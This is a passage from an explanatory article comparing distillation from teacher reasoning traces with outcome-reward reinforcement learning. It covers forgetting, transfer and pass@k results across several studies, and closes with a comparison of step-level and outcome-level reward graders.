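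Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own responses in this way produces the always-correct behaviour closest to the original model's. They measure closeness with the reverse of D, which weights responses by the new model's probabilities. In the digit experiment, this reverse divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as D, explaining 93% of the variation.

The students in the mathematics experiment only partly fit the explanation. On IFEval prompts, Huan and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.283 for the student trained with thinking off and 0.019 for the student rewarded for correct answers. When asked for a resignation email, an imitating student produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, including several uses of "Wait". The rewarded student produced 14 such tokens.

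But they also measured how far the students' internal activations had shifted, and the size of the shift did not match the scores. On the tests that need little reasoning, the activations shifted about as far in the student trained with thinking on (38.2) as in the rewarded student (36.9), but the rewarded student's average score was 32 points higher. The activations of the student trained with thinking off shifted three times as far (113.7), and it still scored 8 points higher than the one trained with thinking on. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that changes in activations predict forgetting poorly.

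Drift also explains retention better than it explains transfer. A student model that barely changes will keep its skill in chemistry, but it has to change in some useful way to improve there.

### When other groups repeated the comparison

Two later studies trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics, either to imitate Qwen3-32B's thinking traces or by rewarding correct final answers. Cheng and colleagues used Huan's questions and nearly the same training schedule. Ren and colleagues used their own questions and trained both students for the same number of updates.

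| Study and training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huan**, untrained | 13.0 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 69.2 |
| Traces, 1.5 passes | 52.0 | 55.9 | 21.9 | 42.3 |
| Outcome reward | 55.7 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 70.0 |
| **Cheng**, untrained | 14.3 | 42.4 | 29.4 | 66.2 |
| Traces, 1.5 passes | 63.0 | 56.1 | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| Outcome reward | 33.1 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 59.6 |
| **Ren**, untrained | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
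| Traces, 8 passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Outcome reward | 19.7 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 65.9 |

Imitating traces raised graduate-level science scores by at least 13 points in all three studies. Programming and instruction following got worse only in the two short runs, which supports the reply by Ren's group that these students had stopped training too early.

The results of outcome reward varied much more. The rewarded students scored between 19.7% and 55.7% on AIME 2024, although they started from the same model. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the imitating student scored higher on all five reasoning tests, but the rewarded student had learned comparatively little mathematics. They warn that the two runs used different amounts of computation and that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. For instance, rewarding well-formatted responses even when the answer was wrong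 raised the rewarded student's IFEval score from 65.9% to 69.7%, slightly above the imitating student's, but lowered all five of its reasoning scores by up to 3 points.

Ren's rewarded student also outscored the student trained on short worked solutions to the same questions, by 4.2 points on MATH500, 2.9 on GPQA and 3.7 on LiveCodeBench. So in this study, a student told only whether its own answers were correct learned slightly more about reasoning than one trained on short solutions, but much less than one trained on full traces.

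The rerun by Cheng and colleagues also shows that rewarding correct answers does not reliably protect other skills. The rewarded Qwen student scored lower than the untrained model on 6 of 14 tests outside mathematics. On one test of tool use, its score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. When asked for facts about axolotls, the untrained model made the single correct request to a database. The rewarded student made the same request but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so its response was wrong.

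They also trained Gemma 3 12B, which had already learned to follow instructions. With outcome reward, it got worse on 10 of the 14 tests, mostly by a few points. After imitating the traces, it got worse on all 14, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 30.5% to 8.9%. On the four separate mathematics tests, it improved on only two. The teacher came from the Qwen family, so its reasoning may have been further from what Gemma would write. Gemma may also have recovered less than the other models after the same 1.5 passes through the data.

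The most extreme losses in this study are again weak evidence of lost knowledge. Both students trained by imitation scored 0.0% on a set of science questions, even though the Qwen student had gained almost 14 points on GPQA. The science test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, while GPQA allowed 32,768, so the students probably hit the limit before they answered.

### Methods the student would never have found

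A rewarded student can learn only from its own responses, whereas a teacher can demonstrate a method that the student would almost never try. To test whether this matters, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. A model with only a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

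Models rewarded for correct answers outperformed their base models with one attempt per question, but the base models did better when both had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

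Trace distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. This suggests the traces taught it new ways to solve problems. But the distilled and reward-trained models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the size of the training set could also explain the difference. The comparison covers only one student model and only mathematics.

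Cheng and colleagues found that outcome reward can widen coverage as well as narrow it. With 1,024 attempts, their Qwen student trained with outcome reward solved 25 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, compared with 27 for its base model. On AIME 2025, the student solved 25 and the base model 23. The base model's lead on AIME 2024 came from two problems, one of which it solved three times and the other once. In BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes, coverage rose from 34% to 51%.

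They also had another model sort responses to 240 questions by solution method. The average number of methods in 16 responses to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reward training. About 13% of the rewarded student's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the student's 16 programs used a faster search. Sixteen responses can easily miss a method that the base model uses occasionally, so this is weak evidence that the method was new.

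In the mathematical model that Cheng and colleagues built on these results, reward strengthens every method that works on the training questions and keeps the student's existing preferences among them, while imitation strengthens only the methods the teacher demonstrated. The imitating student therefore does well on an unfamiliar task if the teacher's methods apply there and badly if they do not, which fits its large gains in science and large losses elsewhere. The mathematical model assumes a fixed set of methods, so it cannot represent a student that learns a new one.

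### Grading each step or only the result

Other researchers have studied whether step-by-step supervision transfers better when it is used to train a grader instead of a student. A grader is a model that scores solutions, for example to choose the best of many attempts. An outcome grader learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer was correct, while a step grader learns from a label for each step. Both read the whole solution, so they differ in their labels, not in whether they see the steps.

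*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported an influential result in favour of step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. This grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The researchers tested the graders on recent exam questions, where each grader chose among 100 solutions. Majority vote picks the most common answer.

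| Exam | Questions | Step grader | Outcome grader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step grader kept its advantage on the chemistry and physics exams, where the outcome grader did worse than majority voting. But the two exams together have only 105 questions, and the graders had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues also ran a matched comparison with smaller models, and the step grader again did better, but they tested it only on MATH.

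Two years later, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison and found no such advantage outside mathematics. The researchers built step and outcome graders in two forms, one that outputs only a score and one that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. In mathematics, with human labels, the score-only step grader did better than the score-only outcome grader, as in the earlier work. The researchers then trained graders on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and tested them on those subjects and on separate sets of science, medical and legal questions. On these tests, the two score-only graders performed about equally. The outcome grader that wrote assessments was the best of the four, and the step grader that wrote them was not competitive.

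Lee and colleagues give two reasons. Labelling steps by hand in many fields is expensive, so another language model supplied the labels, some of which were wrong. Long solutions are also hard to grade step by step. The grader's errors compound, so a grader that correctly accepts 98% of sound steps could still reject more than half of all flawless 40-step solutions. A step grader that stops at the first mistake also rejects solutions in which the model later corrects that mistake, as often happens in long reasoning traces.

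Outcome labels have some theoretical support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes rather than step labels grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. That increase can still be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 40-step problem could need 1,600 times as much data.

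Step graders may also transfer poorly because their labels reflect one field's standards of correctness, as *ContextPRM* (2025) argues. Its grader instead learns to judge whether each step follows coherently from the earlier ones, and it selected better answers than previous step graders in subjects outside mathematics.
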